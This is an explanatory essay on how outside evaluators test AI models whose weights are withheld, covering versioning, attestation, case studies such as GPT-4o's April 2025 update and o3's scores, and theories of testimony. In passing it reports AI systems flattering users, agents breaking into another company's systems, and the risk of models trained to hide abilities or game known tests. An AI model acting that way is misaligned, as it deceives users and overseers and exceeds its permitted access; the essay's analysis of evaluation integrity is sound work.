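# Third-party attested evaluation of AI models whose weights are withheld

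## What an attested evaluation claims when the weights stay secret

A third-party evaluation of an AI model is a test that someone other than the model's developer runs and reports. With most leading commercial models, the tester never receives the model, but sends requests over a network to the developer's computers and reads the responses. Everyone else, including customers, insurers, regulators and other researchers, has only the tester's report. This report is an attestation, which is a statement that an identifiable person, body or device offers for others to rely on. Anyone who must decide whether to act on it is called a relying party.

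*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies. It distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises a system, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. A relying party needs an evaluation to learn, for example, that a model refuses most harmful requests, and verification that the model tested is the one it is buying. That verification is hard to supply when nobody outside the company may inspect the weights.

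### Weights, endpoints, digests and signatures

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights file has, for practical purposes, copied the model. Weights are withheld when neither the public nor the evaluator may copy or inspect them.

A hosted model's behavior depends on more than its weights, so two services running the same weights can refuse very different shares of harmful requests. The developer also writes a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), adds filters that block some requests or answers, connects tools such as web search, and picks sampling settings, which control how random the answers are. The configuration consists of all these elements, the weights, and the serving software.

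Customers and testers reach a hosted model through an endpoint, which is a network address plus a model name. The developer can later point the same name at different weights without changing the address or name that people use to send requests.

A digest is a short string that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing anything in the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to rebuild the file from the string or to make two files with the same string. A developer could therefore publish the digest of a weights file without revealing the weights. The digest identifies the file but doesn't show that the file is running anywhere, and it doesn't cover the system prompt, the filters or the rest of the configuration.

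A digital signature ties a statement to a signer. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the private key's holder signed exactly this text and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed statement can still be false. The signer can be a person or a chip, so secure hardware can sign statements about a test.

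### Why both sides keep secrets

Developers withhold weights partly because they are expensive to produce. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars each, an expense that a thief would avoid. Secrecy also guards against misuse, because a stolen copy runs without the developer's filters. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as the model's internal structure and training methods, which can leak even through limited access. Some endpoints return log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model rates each possible next word, and researchers have used them to work out internal dimensions of a commercial model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that even plain question-and-answer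 access lets outsiders extract training data or train an imitation.

Evaluators withhold their test questions because a model that has trained on them scores too high. This often happens by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and another in which the inflation grew with the amount of leakage and the size of the model. A developer who knows the questions could also deliberately train a model to behave safely only on those tasks, or to hide its abilities on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises both concerns. Some questions, such as those about weapons or hacking, are also dangerous to circulate.

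Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars recognised the official test from steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and cut the emission controls whenever it did not detect a test. An AI developer would not need such sophisticated detection, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the system being tested.

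Testing a model through the developer's endpoint keeps the weights secret but exposes the evaluator's questions, since every question arrives at the developer's machines in readable form. Developers can promise not to keep the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could check such a promise. They note that the makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set. An evaluator could instead run the test on its own copy of the weights. However, Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or at the software non-profit OpenMined, know of no outside evaluator who has received the unencrypted weights of a frontier model in order to protect a benchmark.

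### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as log-probabilities or activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer). With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect all of the internals and train the model further.

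None of these levels requires the evaluator to have the weights, since a developer can keep the file on its own servers and expose internal signals through an interface. An evaluator who reads activations through that interface learns more about the model, but must still trust the developer that the activations come from the model named in the report. An evaluator who holds the file can compute its digest and knows what is running.

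Access to a model's internal signals makes some kinds of cheating easier to catch. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors and varied what they could see. In one experiment, the auditor had to tell whether a developer had passed on the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input, and access to the hidden layers was decisive. In another, which measured how differently a model treats two groups of people, extra queries and computing power helped more than extra access. Both experiments audited small classifiers that the researchers had built, so the effects may differ in size for commercial language models.

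Evaluators also have limited time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to the Astra model before its release but got four. According to a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

Some recent arrangements give outside evaluators more access. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work with model checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code and training data (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected to the narrow scope of each assignment and to restrictions on which employees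 the assessors may talk to.

### Model K and the hospital

Take an invented case. An evaluator reports that Model K refuses 98% of the requests in a private test set of harmful requests. A hospital reads the report and buys a service sold as Model K, in the belief that the service will refuse about 98% of such requests. That belief hangs on four links:

1. Loading: the weights and configuration that answered the questions were the ones the report names.
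2. Testing: the test ran as the report describes.
3. Reporting: the published result is what the test produced, unaltered and complete.
4. Delivery: the service the hospital bought is the system the report names as tested.

Any one of them can break while the other three hold.

Loading fails if the report names the March release of Model K with its standard filters, but the endpoint was serving a more cautious variant that day. The developer may have tuned the variant for the evaluation, or an engineer may have forgotten to switch off an experimental filter. The hospital receives exactly the March release, but the 98% figure describes the variant. Bucknall and colleagues argue that developers have a continuing incentive to swap versions, because the one that pleases customers may differ from the one that does well in an audit. An evaluator may be unable to tell from the endpoint which version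 is running.

A testing failure can be unintentional. For example, a grading program might count every empty reply as a refusal when an overloaded endpoint has returned many empty replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview warned that the model's scores on one public benchmark might not match earlier figures, because Anthropic had found successful answers marked as wrong. Leaked questions are also a testing failure, because once the model has trained on them, the test is no longer the private one the report describes.

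Reporting can mislead even when every published number is correct. The evaluator might run three private test sets and find that Model K refuses 70% of the requests in two of them. If the contract lets the developer veto publication, the developer can withhold those two results and publish only the 98%. Trask and colleagues cite a real case of selective reporting, in which a leading AI company entered 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best scorer. Brundage and colleagues say that developers usually grant non-public access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

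The Hugging Face investigation is one example of such terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside inquiry. Goyal and colleagues list the conditions: six days at OpenAI's offices, seven questions agreed in advance, no queries to the main model involved, and a right for OpenAI to redact non-public information. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a narrower right for his own company, which could cut proprietary or security-sensitive material but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards was unpersuaded, telling Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that redaction would depend on politics and commerce. Government testers face the same suspicion. The US body that assesses AI models has stopped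 publishing its research, and critics fear that its findings could be altered or muted, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Delivery can fail after everyone has done their job, because the deployed system can still change. The developer might revise the system prompt in May, a reseller might run a compressed copy of the weights to save money, or the hospital's supplier might turn off a filter because it kept blocking doctors' questions about overdoses. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It is also difficult to decide how much Model K can change before it no longer counts as the same model.

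The hospital needs all four links to hold, so moderate doubts about each add up. If it gives each link a 95% chance of holding and treats the failures as independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Perfect proof of loading would raise that only to about 86%. The failures may not be independent, since a developer who would cheat at loading might also cheat at delivery. Without the independence assumption, the chance that all four hold is between 80% and 95%.

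None of this shows whether a refusal rate is worth knowing. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A user can start innocently and rephrase a request over twenty messages. Even if all four links are sound, the hospital could learn little from the refusal rate that applies to its patients.

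### What readers took on trust about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and chose not to make it generally available, largely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Most other people had to rely on reports such as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

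The post identifies the loaded model only by a name and a date: "Claude Mythos Preview (announced on 7th April)". It gives no snapshot identifier, digest or list of the safeguards in force. According to Anthropic's system card, the evaluations it reports used the final snapshot with safeguards unless otherwise stated, but one outside tester of cyber capabilities had "an early snapshot". The card doesn't name the tester, though it was probably AISI, because the findings closely resemble AISI's.

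The guess matters because the versions differed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an "early" version and a much stronger "April" version, both known as Mythos Preview, and explains that some benchmark results came from the weaker version while the partners received the stronger one. Readers who thought they disagreed about one model were partly discussing two. In May, AISI reported that what it called a newer checkpoint completed one of its tests in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 in April (quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts per batch, a single unchanged system with a success rate in that range would produce a gap of three or more between two batches about a quarter of the time, so an outsider could not have inferred from those scores that the model had changed.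 The newer checkpoint also completed a test that the April one had not, which is better evidence of a change, but the clearest evidence is AISI's own statement that the checkpoint was newer.

The post is stronger on testing, where it gives the number of attempts, the computing budget for each, and a test the model failed as well as those it passed. But outsiders could not repeat the work because both the model and AISI's main tests were private. The post does not state the terms of access or whether Anthropic reviewed the text, so readers have to rely on AISI's reputation to trust the reporting.

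The gap is clearest in delivery. If the April figures came from the early snapshot, the partners were using a more capable model than the one those figures describe. Another tester, Andon Labs, examined an earlier version for ruthless conduct in a simulated business, and Anthropic wrote that it regretted being unable to provide the final model. That admission is useful to a relying party, but Anthropic could have chosen not to make it.

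In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AISI while granting access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

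## When the tested model and the deployed model count as the same

Whether the hospital is still using the model the evaluator tested depends on which finding it wants to rely on. If its supplier rewrites Model K's system prompt in May, the weights stay the same, so the findings in the evaluator's March report about what a thief could do with stolen weights still hold. But the 98% refusal rate may have changed.

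### Three standards of sameness

One possible standard is that the tested and deployed systems run the same weights file, which anyone who holds both files can check by comparing their hashes. Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023), in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, suggested that a provider could send a hash of the weights with each answer, so that users of a proprietary model could tell whether the weights had changed. They thought this would work well where users trust the provider to report the hash faithfully.

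Identical configuration is a stricter standard than identical weights, because the rest of the system must match too. Two identical configurations can still answer the same question differently, since most services choose words partly at random, but over many questions their results should differ only by chance.

The most flexible standard is similar behaviour. Two systems count as the same for a particular claim if the claim holds for both within a stated margin, even if they share neither weights nor prompt. A compressed copy of Model K that refuses 97% of harmful requests is close enough for a hospital that requires at least 95%. Whether two systems count as the same also depends on the property being claimed. If two versions each refuse 980 of the same 1,000 requests, the 20 that one answers may all differ from the 20 that the other answers. A claim about the refusal rate would carry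 over from one version to the other, but an assurance that the model never explains how to make a particular poison would not.

A finding about the weights themselves, such as what a thief could do with a stolen copy or what a researcher saw in the model's activations, applies to the deployed model only if its weights are identical to the tested model's. For most questions about a service, identical weights are not enough. For example, in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai chat service improved the model's handling of harmful requests, with no change to the weights.

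Identical configuration is the right standard for reproducing an exact measurement or investigating a past event. If Model K recommends a dangerous dose to a nurse, an investigator needs the exact configuration that produced the answer, because a similar one may lack whatever caused the error.

Identical configuration is too strict a standard for a hospital deciding whether to rely on a report over the coming year. Providers often update their serving software and replace hardware, and the hospital gains nothing by discarding its evaluation whenever the service moves to new machines. It needs the deployed model to behave similarly to the tested one. That standard is the hardest to check, because someone has to retest the deployed system for the property in question, and statistical tests of sameness have limits. An unchanged configuration is still valuable evidence because it makes the retest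 unnecessary.

### Referential stability

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give a formal account of when a name is good enough to carry a safety claim. They start with identifiers, such as model names and endpoints, and with the configurations that those identifiers lead to. A *resolution* is a mapping from identifiers to configurations:

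r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

Here I is the set of identifiers, S is the set of configurations relevant to the claims at issue, and ⊥ means that an identifier refers to no configuration. The configuration r(i) is the *referent* of the identifier i.

Stability is relative to a context C, which can be a period of time, a jurisdiction, a group of users or a combination of these. The resolution r is stable for i over C, written stable(r, i, C), if i leads to the same configuration at every observation within C. The hospital's context might be its own account, in its country, for the next twelve months. A name could be stable over that context but unstable over a wider one, because providers sometimes serve different configurations to different regions or account types, or test an update on a small share of users.

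Model names resemble the identifiers in Git, a tool that programmers use to track versions of their code. A plain name such as "gpt-4o" is like a Git branch name, which moves to newer versions by design. A dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is like a Git tag, which marks a fixed version by convention but can be moved, so users depend on the provider keeping its promise not to move it. Git also has commit hashes, which are digests of the content, so each one always refers to the same version. Users of hosted models generally have no equivalent identifier.

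A safety claim about the system called i, for use in context C, is *bound* if stable(r, i, C) holds and r(i) ≠ ⊥. Without the second condition, a claim about a retired model whose name consistently leads to no configuration would count as bound. A claim that fails either condition is *unbound*. An unbound claim may be true of the configuration the evaluator tested, but nobody in C can reliably get from the name to that configuration. The context has to include the test itself, because the name could lead to one configuration throughout the hospital's contract but have led to a different one when the evaluator used it in March.

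Ristea and Mavroudis then split every claim that a system has some property into two assertions. The *substantive* part is that someone evaluated a configuration and it had the property. The *referential* part is that other people who use the name in C reach that configuration. For Model K, the substantive part is that some configuration refused 98% of the test requests, and the referential part is that the hospital's service is that configuration. Better test questions strengthen only the substantive part. A bound claim can still be false if the evaluator tested the right system badly.

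The definition first requires the same configuration at every observation, but then calls a resolution unstable when the name leads to more than one "materially different" configuration. On a strict reading, a new server is enough to break the link between a model and every claim about it. On a looser reading, someone must decide which changes are material to the claim, which brings back the standard of similar behaviour. A similar question arises under California's frontier AI law, which Ristea and Mavroudis describe as requiring developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification".

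Unstable names also make it harder to learn from a failed replication. Suppose a second laboratory queries Model K and finds a refusal rate of 91%. The first laboratory may have been wrong, the two may have measured differently, or the developer may have changed the system. Differences in measurement can have a large effect. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting answers phrased as "The best answer is A", its overall score for Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Scout's weights are public, so anyone could check that jump by rerunning the same file under both scoring rules. With withheld weights and an unstable name, an outsider cannot ensure that both tests use the same model.

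Most instability comes from routine maintenance, but Ristea and Mavroudis also consider a provider that changes the configuration and tunes the new one to reproduce the old answers to questions a verifier is likely to ask. Even without such tuning, regulators may not know which version they are dealing with. After reports in December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, the European Commission opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis say it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy.

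### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

Some of OpenAI's API responses include a field called system_fingerprint, a short label that is more specific than the model name. OpenAI says the label identifies the backend configuration that served the request, and advises developers to treat a new label as a sign that the system has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the label could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 labels, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent requests in batches of 100, always with the same prompt and random seed and a temperature of zero, which makes a model favour its most likely next word. Every request came from one account in the United States, so any change had to come from OpenAI's side.

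| Model name | Share of the commonest label | Distinct labels |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The dated names are supposed to refer to fixed snapshots, but even the most stable one returned 37 different labels in two months. An evaluator who recorded the label during a test would probably see a different one on the next request, and could not conclude anything from the difference.

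However, a changed label need not mean changed weights or behaviour. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the label depends on, and a software update or a different type of chip might alter it. The study counted labels and did not compare the answers that came with them. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no endpoint had a stable enough resolution. That goes further than their data if only material differences count. Later in the paper, they treat the variation as noise that anyone identifying a model by its answers must tolerate without inferring that the model has changed. Their data more firmly support the conclusion that outsiders cannot use the label to establish that nothing changed.

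A label might help a customer tell which snapshot answered, provided that OpenAI fills in the field honestly. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 labels with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the undated name led to that snapshot at the time. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no labels with any other name. One would expect this pattern if each snapshot ran on many slightly different backends, each with its own label. The labels are becoming less useful, however, because OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer Responses interface.

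The study also varied only the time of the request, so a hospital in another country, or with another type of account, might have gotten different labels.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The GPT-4o sycophancy episode shows that a deployed system can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that on 24 and 25 April the company replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that had been through new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to people. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

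Within about a week, ChatGPT users therefore had the old model, a retrained model, the retrained model with a different prompt, and then the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o. The retraining changed the weights, while Sunday's patch changed only the prompt. Such retraining was not unusual, since OpenAI says it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT the previous May, each involving new post-training.

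Similar behaviour is harder to judge for the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality "generally looked good", and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. An earlier finding about GPT-4o's mathematics probably still held after the update, but a finding that it gave balanced advice to someone in distress did not. OpenAI's checks missed this change because none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Two versions can pass the same tests and still differ on the property a relying party cares about, so evidence of similar behaviour covers only the properties that someone measured.

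Findings from before 24 April applied again once OpenAI finished rolling back its update, though users had to rely solely on OpenAI's statement that the earlier version was back. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

### o3 before and after its release

In December 2024 the non-profit ARC Prize announced OpenAI o3's scores on its semi-private set of visual puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the model scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the same puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

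OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested. The released model was tuned for chat and other products, accepted images, and had less computing available per question. OpenAI also said that the tested version's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released model was not directly trained on it. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and the published results are not enough to separate their effects. Raising the reasoning setting from low to medium added 12 points, so a report needs to state the settings even if it identifies the exact weights.

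At the high setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were right. ARC Prize left this result off the leaderboard because the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be the easier ones, so the 82% doesn't show that the released model matched the December scores.

The two versions of o3 fail all three standards. The December scores remain good evidence that OpenAI had built a system that could solve most of the puzzles when given enough computing, which matters to anyone forecasting AI progress or preparing for a more capable release. But they were a poor guide to what a subscriber would get in April. ARC Prize added a note to its original post saying so, and its April analysis calls the tested model "o3-preview". The separate names help later readers keep the two sets of scores apart, but they came too late for anyone who had already relied on the December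 announcement.

### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

When Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) advertised "an experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. That version ranked second, but the standard version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena, which runs the ranking, tested it a few days later. The difference in rank probably exaggerates the difference in quality because, as The Decoder notes, neighbouring models often have very close scores.

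The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its rules. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that customised entries had not been specifically forbidden and that Meta had labelled this one correctly, as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Meta did not mention that the result did not describe the freely available model.

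As far as the published facts show, the identifiers here were stable. One name referred to the experimental version and another to the standard release, but readers mistakenly applied a score from one to the other. More precise names would not have prevented this unless the report also said which products its findings covered. The public weights did not help either, because someone who downloaded Maverick could compute the file's digest but would have needed a digest of the experimental version to find that the two differed.

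Voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, so the ranking is valid for that version. It may also indicate how well Meta can tune a model to please voters. The 32nd-place ranking was the relevant evidence for a business choosing a model to download, but it came after the launch publicity.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* calls Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Fable is available to the general public, with extra safeguards against dangerous uses in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users of Mythos. According to the system card, the two have identical weights, so they count as the same model if only the weights must match, but not if the configuration must match too.

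Whether a finding about the tested model also applies to the deployed one depends on whether it shows that an ability is present or absent. If a test with the filters off finds that the model cannot design a new biological weapon, adding a filter will not give it that ability. The finding therefore also covers the filtered product, provided that the product has no extra tools and the test brought out the model's full ability. Anthropic uses this reasoning when it evaluates Mythos 5.1 to learn what the underlying model can do. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. If that judgment is correct, it also applies to Fable 5.1.

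A test result for Mythos, the unfiltered model, may not hold for Fable, the filtered one, or vice versa. Even if Mythos can write a working cyberattack, a member of the public may not be able to get one from Fable. Fable's refusal to write one doesn't show that Mythos, or a stolen copy of the weights, would also refuse. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) for Fable 5.1, but that result applies only to the filtered configuration. Findings about usefulness may not carry over either, because Anthropic expects Fable's filters to go on blocking some harmless requests. A biologist who chooses Fable because of Mythos's scores in the life sciences may find that it declines part of the work.

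The system card says it will identify the configuration evaluated in each section, which many reports do not do. But it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. Those are different configurations, and a vetted laboratory would want to know which one produced the figures and which one it will receive.

Anthropic also makes "helpful-only" versions, which it uses in some tests and describes as having no safeguards. It says outside evaluators may receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Training changes the weights, so a version that skipped this training is a different model under even the loosest reading of identical weights. Its results roughly indicate what someone could get from the released model after training away its refusals, but not how often the released model refuses.

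Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that an earlier release, Claude Fable 5, handed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. An evaluator who put dangerous biology questions to Fable 5 would partly have been testing Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had later substituted another fallback model, customers could have received quite different answers to those questions even though Fable 5's weights were unchanged. A report on such a service has to identify every set of weights that can answer and the rule for choosing between them.

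### Quantised copies

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. Llama 4 Scout's 109 billion weights take up about 218 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At 4 bits they take up about 55, which lets Meta fit the model on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Rounding the weights this way changes the file and therefore its digest. A digest cannot show how much two files differ, so a lightly rounded copy of Model K fails the comparison just as an unrelated model would.

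Requiring identical weights is too strict for many claims about quantised copies, whose weights are rounded versions of the original's. Facts about the original's training, such as which data the developer used, still hold for the copy. Findings about behaviour carry over only if someone has tested the copy or has good evidence that this kind of rounding barely changes the relevant behaviour. Good average scores may not be enough, because rounding could make the copy comply with requests that the original only just refused.

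Customers may not know that they have a quantised copy. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that an outside company hosting a model may compress or replace it while keeping the model's name. Developers can also compress their own models. The simplest remedy in that case is to give evaluators the compressed version that customers will use.

If the evaluator tested the original, the hospital has to decide how much change it can accept. Suppose the original Model K refuses 98% of harmful requests and the quantised copy refuses 96%. The copy still meets a 95% minimum. But it answers 40 of every thousand harmful requests where the original answered 20, so a hospital that had staffed its human review based on the original figure would have twice as many harmful answers to catch.

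## When an evaluator's word is good evidence

The hospital cannot compare the original Model K with the copy it bought, because it has neither file. It has the evaluator's statement that the March release refused 98% of the harmful requests, and perhaps another that customers receive the same system. These statements are testimony, meaning that a person or organization offers them as a reason to believe something.

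Few philosophers deny that someone's word often justifies belief, but they have argued since the eighteenth century about when it does. David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert, 2018, *Testimony*). The dispute is about where the justification comes from, and each answer requires different things of someone reading an evaluation report.

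### Hume, Reid, Coady and Fricker

In his essay on miracles, Hume argued that our only reason to believe witnesses is that we have found their reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to ordinary inference from experience.

Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology*, an open textbook, sets out a modern version in two steps. Experience shows that people mostly assert only what they have evidence for, so an assertion is a sign that the speaker has some evidence. And a sign that someone has evidence for a claim is some evidence for the claim. The hospital can apply both steps to the evaluator's report, but the report can't give it better evidence than the evaluator has. If the evaluator's only reason for believing that the March release answered the questions is that the developer said so, the hospital has indirect evidence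 of a developer's statement.

A reader who follows Hume needs a record of how often this evaluator's past statements turned out to be true, and those statements must be of the same kind as the one being judged. An evaluator may have published thirty refusal rates for models with public weights, all of which other laboratories reproduced. That is good evidence that the evaluator measures refusals accurately, but little evidence of how often it is right about which model is running on someone else's computers.

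Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, replied that trust comes before evidence, because people are naturally disposed to believe what others tell them. He called this disposition the principle of credulity, and Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology* describes it as a right to trust the word of others. Reid argued that if credulity came from experience, it would be weakest in children and grow with age, but children believe almost everything and learn to doubt. C. A. J. Coady, in his 1992 book *Testimony*, added that most of us do not have the record Hume asks for, because most of the facts we would compare reports with also came from other people.

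Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that children may have more evidence than Reid's side allows. A small child hears people talk about a cat or a toy in plain view, and can see that the speaker is looking at it. The child could therefore learn from experience that people mostly talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman does not press the point, but a reader of an evaluation report, such as the hospital, lacks this kind of evidence because it cannot see what the evaluator was looking at.

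On Reid's and Coady's view, the hospital may accept the report unless it has a reason not to. Goldman quotes a similar principle from the philosopher Tyler Burge, who says people may accept what others present as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". The exception matters here because the developer profits from a good result, controls the endpoint and often chooses the evaluator. Someone who trusts by default could reasonably accept the evaluator's scores and still suspend judgement about which model produced them.

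Elizabeth Fricker argued in "Against Gullibility" (1994) that hearers have no right to believe speakers without assessing them. A hearer has to stay alert for signs of insincerity or incompetence, although much of this monitoring can be automatic. In conversation, a hearer can notice hesitation or a change of subject. A published report offers far fewer signs, so its reader has to look at what the evaluator discloses, such as who paid for the evaluation, how long access lasted, who chose the model snapshot, and who saw the draft.

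UK AISI summarises advice from its Canadian counterpart that evaluators should state their aims and methods clearly even when they withhold dangerous test data. Naming the funder or the length of access would not reveal such data, so safety does not justify omitting those facts. But Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall right now".

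These philosophers disagree deeply about trust in ordinary conversation, but all of them would advise the hospital to look for more evidence about this particular evaluator. Hume would find the evaluator's record too short, Reid and Coady would find reasons for doubt, and Fricker would find too few signs to monitor.

### Goldman's evidence for novices

Goldman leaves the older dispute open and asks what evidence a novice can realistically get when choosing between two experts who disagree about a subject the novice cannot judge. He lists five sources: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

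Arguments are of limited help to a novice because many of the statements in them are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, which means a novice cannot tell whether they are true. A hospital, for example, cannot tell whether a grading program handles half-hearted refusals sensibly. A novice can assess *exoteric* statements. A procurement officer with no training in machine learning can ask how the evaluator knew which model was running, and can recognise "the developer told us" as a weak answer.

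Goldman also thinks a novice can learn from watching experts debate. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other cannot, the first probably knows more, even if the novice cannot follow the rebuttals. Goldman warns that skilled debaters can appear better informed than they are. Courts hold such debates through cross-examination, but the hospital will rarely see one because few rival evaluators have had access to the same model.

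Credentials are scarce in this field. At a workshop in October 2024, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed to the lack of clear frameworks showing which evaluators are trustworthy and in what areas, according to the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker. Several evaluators have since adopted AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio used when it reported its shortened access to OpenAI's Astra model. Its questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest help a reader judge an evaluator's independence more than its skill.

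A novice can often get information about interests more easily. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies fund research on their more promising drugs. Even so, a reader who knew only that a drug company had paid for a study would have good reason to discount a favourable conclusion.

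Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence about whether to trust the expert. A novice cannot check an expert's answer when it is given, but may be able to later. Only specialists can now work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Some claims about AI models also become checkable. If an evaluator predicts that users will get past Model K's filters within a month of release, everyone can soon see whether they did. But outsiders may never be able to check a claim that the endpoint served the March release on a particular afternoon, because the developer keeps the logs and the weights. Track records are therefore least informative about loading, the link between the answers and the model that the report names.

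### What the evaluator knows first-hand

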